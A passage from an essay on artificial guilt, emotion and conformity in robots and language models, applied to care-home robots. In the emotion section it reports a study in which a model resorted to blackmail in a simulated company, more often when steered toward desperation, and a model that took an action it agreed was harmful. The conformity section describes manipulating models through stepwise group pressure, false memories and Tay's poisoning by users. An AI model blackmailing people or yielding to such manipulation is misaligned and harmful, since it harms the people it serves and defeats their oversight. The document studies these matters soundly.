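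Each function of guilt therefore has a possible substitute. In people, however, the same unpleasant state marks the act as wrong, moves the offender to make amends and reassures others, even for offences nobody planned for. A designer who replaces guilt with separate mechanisms has to get each one working and ensure that they all respond to the same events.

### Guilt as a threshold

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe an artificial version of guilt for an armed drone, which they tested in simulation. Before the drone fires, an "ethical governor" checks the action against the laws of war and the rules of the mission, and blocks it if a prohibition applies or if nothing obliges the drone to fire. After the drone fires, an "ethical adaptor" compares the actual damage with the damage the drone predicted. If the difference exceeds a set margin,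 the adaptor raises a number that represents guilt. Criticism from human operators can also raise this number.

The rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅.

V_guilt is the current amount of guilt, Max_guilt is a limit fixed in advance, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions the drone may take. Guilt never falls during a mission. As it rises toward the limit, the adaptor disables weapons one class at a time, starting with the most destructive. Once guilt passes the limit, P_l-ethical is empty. The drone can still do reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until people have reviewed the mission or an operator has overridden the restriction and accepted responsibility for doing so.

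To decide how much guilt an event should add, Arkin and colleagues adapted a psychological model by Smits and De Boeck, which estimates how likely a person is to feel guilty. They use

guilt = a × (β − θ),

where β measures how bad the outcome was, θ is the robot's own threshold for guilt, and a is a factor that depends on the importance of the mission. In their demonstration, each noncombatant casualty adds 1 to β. Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance could justify add 50 for each level by which the drone had underestimated them, and excess damage to buildings adds 25 in the same way. A single friendly casualty produces the maximum guilt.

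The simulated drone bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian harm, but kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. With a = 0.75 and no threshold to subtract, its guilt is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, which is enough to disable the bombs. At the next target the drone has to use missiles, and more noncombatants die than it predicted. Its guilt reaches the limit of 100, and the drone loses all its weapons.

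Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily to show that the mechanism works. The factor a is 1 for unimportant missions and 0.5 for very important ones, so the first strike would have produced 77 units of guilt on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on a very important one. The adaptor therefore restrains the drone least on the missions its commanders consider most important. People may well excuse more harm when a lot is at stake, but allowing for this in the drone is a military policy decision, and the word "guilt" makes that easy to overlook.

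The researchers expect their design to suit health care too. A care robot with an adaptor might lose permission to lift residents after bruising one, then lose permission to carry hot drinks after a second accident, but still deliver laundry. This seems sensible, but it works much like penalty points on a driving licence, which are not an emotion. Arkin and colleagues state in a footnote that "guilt" refers only to the value of the variable and doesn't imply that the robot experiences anything.

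The adaptor also leaves out much of what guilt does. Arkin and colleagues say that guilt concerns a specific act, yet their robot adds all its offences together. If the drone's bombs killed civilians because it had poor information, disabling the bombs does not improve the information, and the missiles may kill civilians too. The design included a review that would turn past mistakes into new prohibitions, but they had not built it. The drone does not try to make amends either. A care home would need something closer to another model they describe, in which a person who has wronged somebody first avoids the victim, then seeks contact once there is a chance to repair the harm.

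*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, a commentary on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that artificial guilt would activate only after a weapon had committed an atrocity. This is true of the adaptor, but the governor is meant to prevent the first atrocity. Human guilt also works in advance, since people avoid acts they expect to feel guilty about. To copy this, a robot would have to estimate how much guilt each option would likely produce and count that against the option before choosing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame already allows something close to this, without reference to emotion.

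Arkin and colleagues did not model compassion, and they found few existing models of it to build on. They maintain that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still exhibits compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. It would be more accurate to say that the lawmakers were compassionate and that the robot only behaves as their norms require.

### Guilt in a population

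Guilt harms the person who feels it, so it is not obvious why it would persist among people who compete. Cimpeanu and colleagues studied this with the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In the basic version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2, so two cooperators each gain 1 point per round and two defectors gain nothing. Each pair plays ten rounds.

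Players using two of the six strategies never feel guilty, and either always cooperate or always defect. The other four defect in the first round and may then feel guilty, which loses them γ points. They differ in two ways. Some switch to cooperation after feeling guilty, while others go on defecting. Some feel guilty whatever their partner feels, and others only if their partner feels guilty too. Cimpeanu and colleagues call this last kind of guilt social. Players with social guilt lose an additional γ_s points, because finding out what a partner feels takes effort.

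For players who switch to cooperation, the rules give the following totals over ten rounds if γ = 1 and γ_s = 0.1:

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Social guilt and social guilt | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Social guilt and non-social guilt | 7.9 | 8 |
| Social guilt and a guiltless defector | −1 | 0 |
| Non-social guilt and a guiltless defector | −10 | 18 |

Players with non-social guilt do slightly better among other guilty players because they don't spend effort watching them. But they do very badly against a guiltless defector, because they cooperate for nine rounds with somebody who never reciprocates.

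The simulated agents tend to copy the strategies of agents that earn more. If A earns f_A and B earns f_B, A copies B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A))), with β set to 1. In a population of 100 where everyone meets everyone, social guilt has the advantage over guiltless defection as long as γ + 11γ_s < 9, so attending to others must reduce an agent's payoff fairly little. The population can also cycle. Social guilt gives way to non-social guilt, which reduces payoffs less, then guiltless defectors exploit the non-social players, and social guilt displaces the defectors again.

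Cooperation was highest when guilt lowered a player's payoff by about as much as cooperating did. If the penalty from guilt is too small, players do best by feeling guilty and defecting anyway. Social guilt gives way to unconditional cooperation when the penalty is too large, and defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators.

Pereira and colleagues had concluded from an earlier model that guilt benefits a player only when it responds to whether the partner feels it too. The 2023 simulations confirm this only for populations where everyone meets everyone. When Cimpeanu and colleagues put 900 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours, some non-social guilt survived because guilty players formed clusters that protected them from defectors. It did even better in networks of 1,000 agents where a few had very many connections, becoming common at every cost tested when cooperation gave the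 partner 4 points. Residents of a care home mostly deal with the same few people each day, so the structured populations are probably the better comparison.

The "guilt" in these simulations is a loss of payoff followed by a change of strategy. O'Connor, in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, points out that games of this kind have players, strategies and payoffs but don't explicitly represent emotions. The simulations therefore show that a guilt-like disposition can benefit a player despite the lost payoff, but not whether an emotion has to produce that disposition. There is some evidence that an emotion does produce it in people. An experiment cited by Cimpeanu and colleagues found that inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative.

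A designer could program robots to cooperate rather than wait for them to evolve, but the robots could still be exploited. A robot that apologised and gave way whenever anyone complained would soon favour the resident who complained most.

### Robots with bodies and empathy

The adaptor's guilt isn't connected to anything that matters to the drone. Balkenius and colleagues instead want robots to learn right and wrong from something like a physiology. They start with simulated hormones and variables that a robot has to keep at healthy levels, which make some events good or bad for the robot itself. The robot then needs six other abilities: developing through interaction, having social emotions, learning by watching others, understanding causes and responsibility, anticipating consequences, and inferring other people's goals.

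In their basic scene, a robot sees one person hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot should connect the cry with the blow, hold the attacker responsible, and respond with something like anger or compassion. That response should lead it to reproach the attacker or step in. It should also remember the victim's reaction when it chooses its own actions, so that it can learn that hitting hurts without hitting anyone.

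The emotions in this proposal are much simpler than human ones. Hope is the expectation of something good and fear the expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief when the bad thing doesn't. The overall value of an emotional state is then

V = hope + relief − fear − frustration.

Shame parallels fear because it is the expectation of a social punishment, such as scorn, and pride parallels hope because it is the expectation of praise. If the robot knocks over a vase and expects a scolding with a strength of 0.8, V is −0.8 until the nurse says it doesn't matter and relief replaces the fear. On this definition, a robot can also be ashamed of something it didn't do, as people sometimes are.

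Shame of this kind is close to a prediction of sanctions combined with a motive to avoid them, and normative competence already requires the prediction. On its own, this shame would disappear whenever the robot was sure that nobody would find out about the vase, whereas human guilt often outlasts the fear of disapproval. Balkenius and colleagues hope to solve this problem by having the robot internalise the reactions it has observed, so that it considers them even when it is alone.

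It is less clear what the physiology contributes. A low battery may give a robot a state that is bad for it, but understanding why a scald is bad for a resident requires much more. A designer could leave out the hormones and make the robot treat cries of pain as bad directly. Balkenius and colleagues would probably reply that such a robot gets its values from outside and won't extend them to new situations. That claim is testable, and they suggest comparing robots with different developmental histories in the three-participant scene, but their paper outlines the programme and does not report such a test.

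Robots that display empathy and other emotions already exist, and *Towards more humane machines* (Paiva, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2018) reviews several. One project, EMOTE, built robot tutors that adjusted their teaching to how engaged a pupil seemed. Children tended to call the empathic robot a friend at first, but after working with it for two months, most called it a classmate. Children who had one short session with a robot without empathy saw it as a tutor. Those who used the empathic robot were very satisfied with it, though the results do not establish that its empathy was the reason.

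A second robot, Emys, played a board game against people and in some sessions said after each game how it had felt, such as frightened of losing. This made no significant difference to how humanlike people found it or how close they felt to it. Emys had won nearly every game, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a less competent version. Participants reported feeling more affect when Emys shared its emotions, but again saw the robot no differently. Paiva and colleagues suspect that competition masked the effect.

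In a team card game, the robot Emys had emotions that depended on its group. It treated its human partner's moves as partly its own, so it responded to a terrible move with shame instead of reproach. The researchers planned to test whether this would make people identify more with the team. A care robot that worked this way might help fix a colleague's mistake without being asked.

These experiments tested how people respond to an emotional robot, and none measured whether emotions made the robot treat anyone better. Arkin warns that artificial emotions are designed to foster attachment to machines, which can harm people if nobody keeps it in check. Many care home residents are lonely, which might make them especially susceptible.

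### Knowing a norm without acting on it

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy and, commonly, persistent antisocial behaviour. People often take it as proof that moral knowledge is useless without emotion. Paiva and colleagues write that psychopaths can follow rules but can't feel that something is morally wrong. They offer no evidence for this, and the research is more divided than their claim suggests.

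In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked small groups of psychopathic and other offenders Turiel's questions about moral and conventional offences. The psychopathic offenders hardly distinguished between the two and seldom mentioned the victim's welfare. This suggested that a lack of feeling had impaired their knowledge of right and wrong as well as their motivation. But their mistake was unexpectedly to treat even conventional offences as wrong regardless of the rules, and they may have been trying to seem reformed.

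Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced this incentive in a 2012 study. They told just over a hundred prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones. A prisoner's overall psychopathy score did not predict how many he got right. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

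Neither study settles the matter. Some components of the psychopathy score predicted worse performance on Aharoni's test. A prisoner could also pass it by knowing what other people call wrong, which some philosophers don't count as moral knowledge. Psychopathic offenders also tend to be impulsive, so a lack of guilt may not be the only cause of their crimes. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that people can have a good deal of moral knowledge without much inclination to act on it.

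Machines can show a similar gap. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI model agreed that an action would be harmful and then took it anyway, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The comparison with psychopathy is loose, because a psychopath has desires that norms obstruct, while a model has whatever tendencies its training produced.

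A robot may also fail to act on a norm for reasons unrelated to caring. The models in *NormAct* that broke the rule despite being given it may have lost track of it while planning, or not recognized that it applied to the mug. Other models may give the task too much weight. Emotions help people with both problems, since guilt interrupts what they are doing and is hard to ignore. A separate program that checks planned actions could also interrupt a robot, but a robot that looked for ways around the check would still be dangerous.

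### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models may have acquired something similar to emotions from the text they learned from, although nobody deliberately gave them any. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers found patterns in these numbers for 171 emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation, and the patterns followed the emotional tone of a conversation.

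The researchers then changed the patterns while the model was running, a technique called steering. Without steering, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in a simulated company. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", the rate rose to 72%. Steering the other way reduced it to zero. The patterns therefore influence the model's actions as well as its words. Because the researchers changed both patterns at once, these figures do not show how much each contributed.

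Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions" but don't claim that it feels them. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross don't accept even the functional claim. They treat consciousness, facial expressions and bodily arousal as inessential, and ask whether the model's states do two things that emotions do in people.

One is to interpret situations flexibly. The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on how they appraise it. The model seems to evaluate context in a comparable way. But Goldenberg and Gross point out that brain imaging has found no consistent signature for each human emotion, so they think a stable pattern for fear in the model looks more like knowledge of the concept than like fear. Their doubt is reasonable, but the comparison is uneven because much of the variability they cite is between people, and imaging measures brain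 activity far more coarsely than researchers can measure a model's.

Emotions also reorganise how the mind works. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts until the danger is over. Goldenberg and Gross argue that a language model can't do this because it performs the same fixed sequence of computations for every piece of text. On their view, an emotion pattern only shifts the output, as any other feature of the context would. However, a model also computes how much weight to give each earlier word, and these weights can change with its internal state even if the sequence of steps doesn't. Researchers could measure whether desperation narrows a model's attention in this sense.

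Goldenberg and Gross would be willing to say that a model had emotions if its states produced a sustained change across several processes, like the change in a frightened crowd. Such a crowd has no single body, but it can still focus on a threat and decide faster.

Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the Anthropic study with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with freely available weights. Nine of the eleven checks succeeded, so emotion patterns are not unique to Claude. But steering had notably different effects on Llama's behaviour than on Claude's. Anyone who wanted to make a care robot calmer by steering its model would therefore have to test the effect on that model.

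### Whether robots would be better without emotions

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think an ethical robot should not have emotions. They argued in 2007 that emotions often carry people away and stop them from following their principles. A machine without emotions would lack this weakness. It would still have to consider other people's feelings, but it could do so by counting suffering as one factor when it chooses an action, so it could avoid frightening a resident without being able to feel fear itself.

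One argument for giving robots emotions is that emotion improves reasoning. Arkin quotes Allen, Wallach and Smit, who contrast the Stoic view that emotions endanger ethical decisions with newer research suggesting that emotions are essential to rational behaviour. But that research is about humans, whose reasoning developed together with their emotions, so it doesn't show that a machine would need them too.

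Paiva and colleagues base their reply on David Hume's view that moral judgements begin with emotion and that reason explains them afterwards. They argue that empathy stops people from harming someone even when a calculation of overall benefit seems to justify it. They also concede much of the Andersons' point by acknowledging that people feel more empathy for members of their own group and for victims they can see. They hope that artificial empathy could preserve concern for others without this bias. A robot with impartial empathy might be hard to distinguish from the Andersons' robot, which counts everyone's suffering equally.

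Balkenius and colleagues doubt that robots can meet the demands of rule-based ethics, which requires a robot to understand its rules fully, foresee the consequences of its actions and perceive its situation accurately. But their own robot would have to recognise pain and work out who caused it, so it would face the same problem of perception.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating emotions as if they all worked the same way. The Andersons object to states that override principles. Arkin and colleagues' adaptor can only remove options from the drone, so its guilt can't make the drone do anything the governor forbids. Desperation in Claude, by contrast, made blackmail more likely, which is the kind of effect the Andersons feared.

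The designers of a rule-based robot can follow the Andersons' advice and leave emotions out. This may not be possible with a language model, because the emotion patterns form during training whether or not anyone wants them. A care home whose robot uses such a model would have reason to check how the robot behaves under pressure, such as when it has fallen far behind with the evening medicines and a resident refuses hers.

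## Sensitivity to group pressure

The people around a robot can also put pressure on it. Suppose a care robot starts clearing cups from the common room at half past eight, and four residents object that cups stay out until nine. Nothing in the robot's training supports their objection. If the robot gives their judgement no weight, it will clear the cups at half past eight every evening. A norm depends partly on what members of a community demand of each other, so a learner has to treat their judgements as evidence, just as it does their sanctions. This is the argument for requiring some sensitivity to group pressure, but it does not establish how much sensitivity a robot needs or to whom.

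In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. In informational conformity, a person follows others because they may know better, as when a new employee lifts a resident the way her experienced colleagues do. In normative conformity, a person follows others to be accepted, as when the employee laughs at an unkind joke about a resident because everyone else is laughing. The term "normative" is confusing here, because a robot could learn norms without wanting acceptance, but it would have to assume that other people know something it doesn't.

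The residents can't all be wrong about a convention, such as how long cups stay out, but they could all be wrong about whether one of them is allergic to nuts. Unless morality is only convention, they could also all be wrong about whether it is acceptable to mock her.

### Asch's lines

The best-known experiments on group pressure are Solomon Asch's, which he described for a general audience in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). A student joined a group of people who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and the student answered at or near the end. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students tested this way gave wrong answers in 36.8% of those rounds. People who did the task alone were right 99% of the time, according to *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018).

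About three quarters of the participants gave in to the group at least once, but most answers were still correct. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticizes psychologists for usually presenting the results as a story about weakness, although they also show a good deal of independence. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) gives conformity rates of almost zero with one opponent, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, and larger groups made little further difference.

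Participants seem to have conformed for both of the reasons Deutsch and Gerard gave. Some concluded that the rest of the group must be right, while others knew the answer but went along with the group because they didn't want to spoil the results. People who could write their answers privately tended to resist the group, which suggests that many of those who gave in publicly had not changed their minds.

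People still give wrong answers to agree with a group when researchers repeat Asch's conformity experiment. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. In their own experiment with 210 people in Bern, the rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also asked political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, and people followed the group 38% of the time.

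People also change their moral judgements under group pressure. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) had 103 people judge at home whether the characters in 20 short stories were good or bad. About two weeks later, each person judged the same characters aloud, after three actors had given the opposite of their first verdict. People changed their judgement 43% of the time, but this includes any changes they would have made without pressure, because the actors contradicted every answer. An earlier study that the paper reviews found that people conformed less when judging violations of moral norms than of social norms or decency, so moral judgements may be somewhat more resistant to pressure than others.

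### How much a majority should count

A robot that follows others for information should give a majority the weight its evidence deserves. Suppose the robot wants to know whether the manager has told staff to keep the garden gate locked. From what it has seen, it puts the chance at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then asks the staff. If each person judges independently and is right with probability q, and a people say yes while b say no, Bayes' rule gives

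new odds = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(a − b).

If q is 0.6, each employee is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Ten yes answers still multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This raises the robot's belief from 0.20 to 0.94, so it should give up its own view.

Suppose only the first employee formed a judgement and the other nine repeated it. The robot hears the same ten answers, but they contain only one judgement, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises its belief to 0.27.

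Most real groups are somewhere between judging independently and simply copying the first answer. Suppose each of the nine repeats the first answer with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise judges independently. If the first answer is yes, each of them says yes with a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 if the manager gave the instruction, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 if she didn't. Each further yes multiplies the odds that she gave it by only 0.92/0.88, about 1.05.

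| How the ten employees reached their answers | Odds multiplied by | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All judged independently | 57.7 | 0.94 |
| Nine repeated the first answer four times out of five | 2.2 | 0.36 |
| Nine always repeated the first answer | 1.5 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, answers from ten people provide about as much evidence as answers from two independent people. The robot can't tell from the answers alone which row applies, so it should ask each employee how they know. "She told me on Monday" is much stronger evidence than "everybody says so".

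The formula also suggests that Asch's participants were doing more than weighing evidence. If one of ten independent employees disagreed, the odds would still rise by a factor of 26. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that conformity in Asch's groups fell from about 32% to 5.5% when a single person gave the right answer. That person's answer probably reduced conformity more by making disagreement bearable than by changing the evidence.

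People copying each other matters less when the question is whether a convention exists. If the residents insist on nine o'clock only because they picked it up from each other, nine o'clock is still the norm.

### Language models among wrong peers

Researchers have adapted Asch's design for language models. They usually let a model answer a question alone, then ask again after showing it answers that they wrote and attributed to several "peers". *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 older models on reasoning questions with six peers. When all the peers were wrong, the largest models from five families abandoned an average of 23.5% of their correct answers. The rate rose to 31.3% if the peers had been right in earlier rounds. Trusting peers with a good record is sensible, though here it led to more errors.

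The models did worse when their peers had a record of wrong answers. When those peers then gave the right answer, the models abandoned 47.2% of the answers they had got right alone. The peers' past errors apparently led the models to reject their own answer once the group agreed with it.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models on three sets of questions. The models gave up this share of their correct answers in favour of the peers' answer:

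| What the peers said | General knowledge | Hard science | Recall of obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct answers that the models abandoned had been lucky guesses, but even answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer often changed when it faced four. The models changed their answers most where they had no way to check them. Peers who expressed great certainty were less persuasive than peers who simply stated an answer, while those who added a short reason were usually slightly more persuasive. A robot learning a home's local norms is much like a model recalling obscure facts. It can't work out from first principles when the cups go back to the kitchen, so it will depend heavily on the group, which is right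 as long as the group is honest.

Soffer and colleagues found a lower rate in 12 open-weight models, which adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers 13.3% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning halved this to 6.7%. Without such reasoning, models told they belonged to Group Blue followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4% of the time and a wrong Green majority 4.2% of the time, although the groups meant nothing. People show the same bias more strongly. But a correct ally from the model's own group did not help it resist a wrong majority from that group, and a correct ally from the other group made it conform more.

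The newest models conform as well. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to fill a gap in each of ten sentences. They asked each question 100 times to measure how peers changed the frequency of each answer. When the peers chose a word that the model itself sometimes used, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 22 percentage points with one peer and by 49 with ten. Nearly all of the increase came with the first five peers. With ten peers, the rise was 30 points for a word that the model never used but that was close in meaning, and zero for a word with a very different meaning.

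These shifts are less worrying than the errors in the other studies, because each gap has several acceptable words. The rates at which language models conform vary too much across studies to support a general figure. They depend on the model, how well it can check the answer, and how far the group's answer is from its own.

### Do models want to be accepted?

Most of these experiments can't separate the two kinds of conformity, because a peer's answer to a factual question could always be evidence about the right answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a question with no right answer: whether a group should display a banana or an apple in its meeting room. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several colleagues preferred the other. Some prompts described the model's vote as secret, and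 others described it as visible to everyone.

Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review, or that the team would go on working together. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, never did. In a larger Llama model, making the vote public and giving the colleagues better information changed the early stages of processing in different ways, which suggests that yielding to social pressure and deferring to better-informed colleagues may have different causes inside a model.

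The results don't show that the models wanted approval. Their training text includes many descriptions of employees voting while their boss watches, and the models may be reproducing that behaviour. In a care home, the behaviour matters more than its cause, because a robot that sides with residents more readily when they can see its choice may act differently once they leave the room.

### Moral and factual questions

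It is still unclear whether models yield to group pressure more easily on moral questions than on factual ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, put both kinds of question to nine mostly older models, then told them that most people, or experts, preferred one of the answers. The models abandoned 37.1% of their correct answers on moral questions and 31.8% on factual ones. They were more likely to correct a mistake than to give up a right answer on factual questions, but about equally likely to do either on moral ones.

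However, before anyone put pressure on them, the models chose the answer labelled correct on only 50.3% of the two-option moral questions, about what random guessing would give, so they could hardly have used the labels to recognise good advice. Two of the nine models also went against the average pattern, switching less on moral questions than on factual ones.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) measured how far models moved from their own first judgement, which meant they didn't need correct answers. They gave seven models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether one may break a promise to prevent serious harm, and had each model discuss them with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. When all three copies disagreed with the model, the five more capable models gave up their first position in 41.5% of trials and the two less capable ones in 91.5%. When one copy agreed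 and two disagreed, the more capable models kept their positions, and three of the five became more confident than when all the copies agreed with them. This is closer to Asch's result with an ally than Soffer and colleagues' result is, but the copies here gave arguments as well as verdicts, so a model that changed its position may have had a good reason.

In another part of the study, models moved readily towards moral positions near their own and much less towards distant ones. On 17 factual questions, distance had no clear effect in three of the four models tested. This hints at a difference between moral and factual questions, but 17 questions are too few to establish one.

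### How a group can corrupt a learner

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn the style of the people it talked to on Twitter. Some users deliberately sent it racist and other offensive messages. It soon posted similar ones, partly because it would repeat a sentence on request, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay in effect treated whoever was talking to it as its community. Most current chatbots do not retrain themselves on each conversation, but a care robot has to remember corrections, so a false one could stay in its memory for months.

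The experiments on language models suggest subtler ways to mislead a model. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou point out that a manipulator could lead a model through a series of small, plausible steps, each supported by a few agents, instead of asking for a large change. They did not test this. In a care home, someone who wanted the robot to leave the medicine cupboard open all day might first persuade it to leave the cupboard open for a minute during the evening round.

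Irrelevant features of a speaker can also influence models. In Bito and colleagues' experiment, four models followed a speaker more often after reading a record of earlier meetings in which others had agreed with that speaker. In three models, part of this effect carried over to a stranger who wore the same colour of shirt. False memories can influence models too. When Wang and Koch told GPT-4o that it had earlier given an answer it hadn't, it came to prefer that answer to its real one in about 90% of trials. Five newer models did so in 12 to 42% of trials.

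A group can unintentionally teach a robot a bad norm. If one employee props open the fire door and nine others copy her, a robot that treats their behavior as ten independent judgments will learn that the door should stay open.

Making a robot better at resisting group pressure also makes it a worse learner. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a right answer when peers were wrong, and how often they accepted a right answer after making a mistake. Every prompt that significantly improved the models' resistance to wrong peers made them less likely to accept corrections. The best published prompt, which encourages a model to reflect, raised the share of right answers kept on general knowledge by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections accepted by 15.3 points. Step-by-step reasoning improved both rates, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work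 out the answer.

Since a robot can't work out most local norms for itself, it needs better evidence about its sources. It should consider whether the people talking to it live or work in the home, and whether they learned the rule independently. It should also require more evidence when a mistake would do more damage, so one visitor's word might be enough to move the cups but never enough to open the medicine cupboard. Some rules should probably hold no matter how many people disagree with them, but that doesn't settle what the robot should do about a bad norm that the whole home accepts.

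### Blame and blameworthiness

A robot that just wants to avoid objections will behave only as well as the people watching it require. Adam Smith thought that a moral person also tries to avoid being blameworthy, that is, deserving blame even if nobody gives it. He called the imagined observer who makes that judgement the impartial spectator. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell base a design target on this distinction and propose a quantity called sanction regret to measure it.

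Let C(s, a) be 1 if the community classifies action a in situation s as punishable and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not anyone actually punishes it. Sanction regret compares the robot with a reference agent that behaves as members do when the system of norms is working stably. It can be written as

sanction regret = E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] for the robot − E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] for the reference agent,

where E is the expected value, t counts time steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later actions count a little less.

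Suppose the robot enters 200 bedrooms in a week and fails to knock 12 times, and residents complain twice. A good employee would have failed to knock on two of those visits, so the robot's sanction regret is 10 if we ignore the discount γ. If the robot learns to skip the knock only when residents are asleep, complaints may fall to zero, but 12 unannounced entries would still give a regret of 10. The measure therefore distinguishes a robot that follows the norm from one that has learned when it can break the norm without drawing complaints.

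A program can calculate this exactly in a simulation, because the designers wrote C, but no care home has such a function. Staff could estimate it by showing a panel of residents and relatives a sample of the robot's actions, including unobserved ones, and asking which were objectionable. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose something similar on a larger scale, with citizens' assemblies and juries whose rulings AI agents could look up as they act. The panel would need recordings from bedrooms, which many residents would refuse to allow, so the estimate would be weakest where unobserved behaviour matters most.

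The harder problem is that C contains the community's own classifications. If the whole home thinks it fine to mock a resident, a robot can join in without adding to its regret. Smith's spectator is impartial and well informed, and so could disagree with everyone in the home. A panel could come closer to that spectator if its members had no stake in the matter, knew the facts and gave their verdicts separately. This would reduce self-interest, ignorance and copying, but not a prejudice that all the members shared, and choosing who counts as impartial already takes some moral judgement. Sanction regret can be used to compute whether a robot keeps a community's rules when nobody would notice, but it can't establish that the rules blame the right things.

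### People who conform to robots

Robots can also influence people. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with sixty adults, who did the task alone, with three human actors or with three small humanoid robots. The actors made the adults less accurate, but the robots had no measurable effect. Among 43 children aged seven to nine, those who sat with the robots were less accurate in the rounds where the robots were wrong, and 74% of their mistakes in those rounds matched the robots' answer. There was no group with child actors, so the experiment can't show whether other children would have influenced them more than the robots did. The children may also have been deferring to the adults who had brought the robots.

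Adults do sometimes conform to robots. A few months earlier, Salomons and colleagues had published an experiment in which 30 adults played a game with three robots that looked like small toy snowmen. The players chose which of six whimsical pictures best matched a word, so there was no obviously right answer. When players saw that the robots had all picked the same picture, and that it differed from their own choice, they switched to it 29% of the time. A control group that couldn't see the robots' choices switched to that picture 6% of the time. Many players stopped conforming after the robots had been wrong.

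The later study by Bocian and colleagues also counts against the idea that adults are immune to pressure from machines. In virtual reality, 138 people judged characters while surrounded by avatars supposedly controlled by either other people or an AI. Participants changed their moral judgements 28% of the time, and it made no difference who they thought was in control. The study used avatars rather than physical robots. Still, the three studies together suggest that adults resist machines mainly when they can see that the machines are wrong, which is rarely as easy with questions about norms as with the length of a line.

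A robot can influence people's moral judgments without expressing an opinion. Jackson and Williams, in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to break a woman's phone. The robot knows of two women with phones, so it asks which one the person means before running the moral checks that might have stopped it from breaking either phone. In their experiments, people who had read or watched an exchange of this kind about a morally objectionable request found the requested action more acceptable than they had before. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports a broader effect of conversation with software, in which people's moral inclinations shifted after they discussed dilemmas with a language model programmed to favour a particular moral outlook.

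A robot may therefore be learning norms it helped to create. Suppose it keeps clearing the cups at half past eight, and after a month the residents have stopped objecting and bring their cups back early. The robot then observes ten people following an early rule and becomes sure that the home has one. In terms of the earlier calculation, the ten residents have copied the robot, so it is counting its own first guess as ten independent votes. The early rule may by now really be the home's norm, which hardly matters with cups but would matter if the robot had taught the residents not to expect a knock. A manufacturer that sold the same robot to a thousand homes could shift the norms of all of them in the same direction without anyone choosing to.

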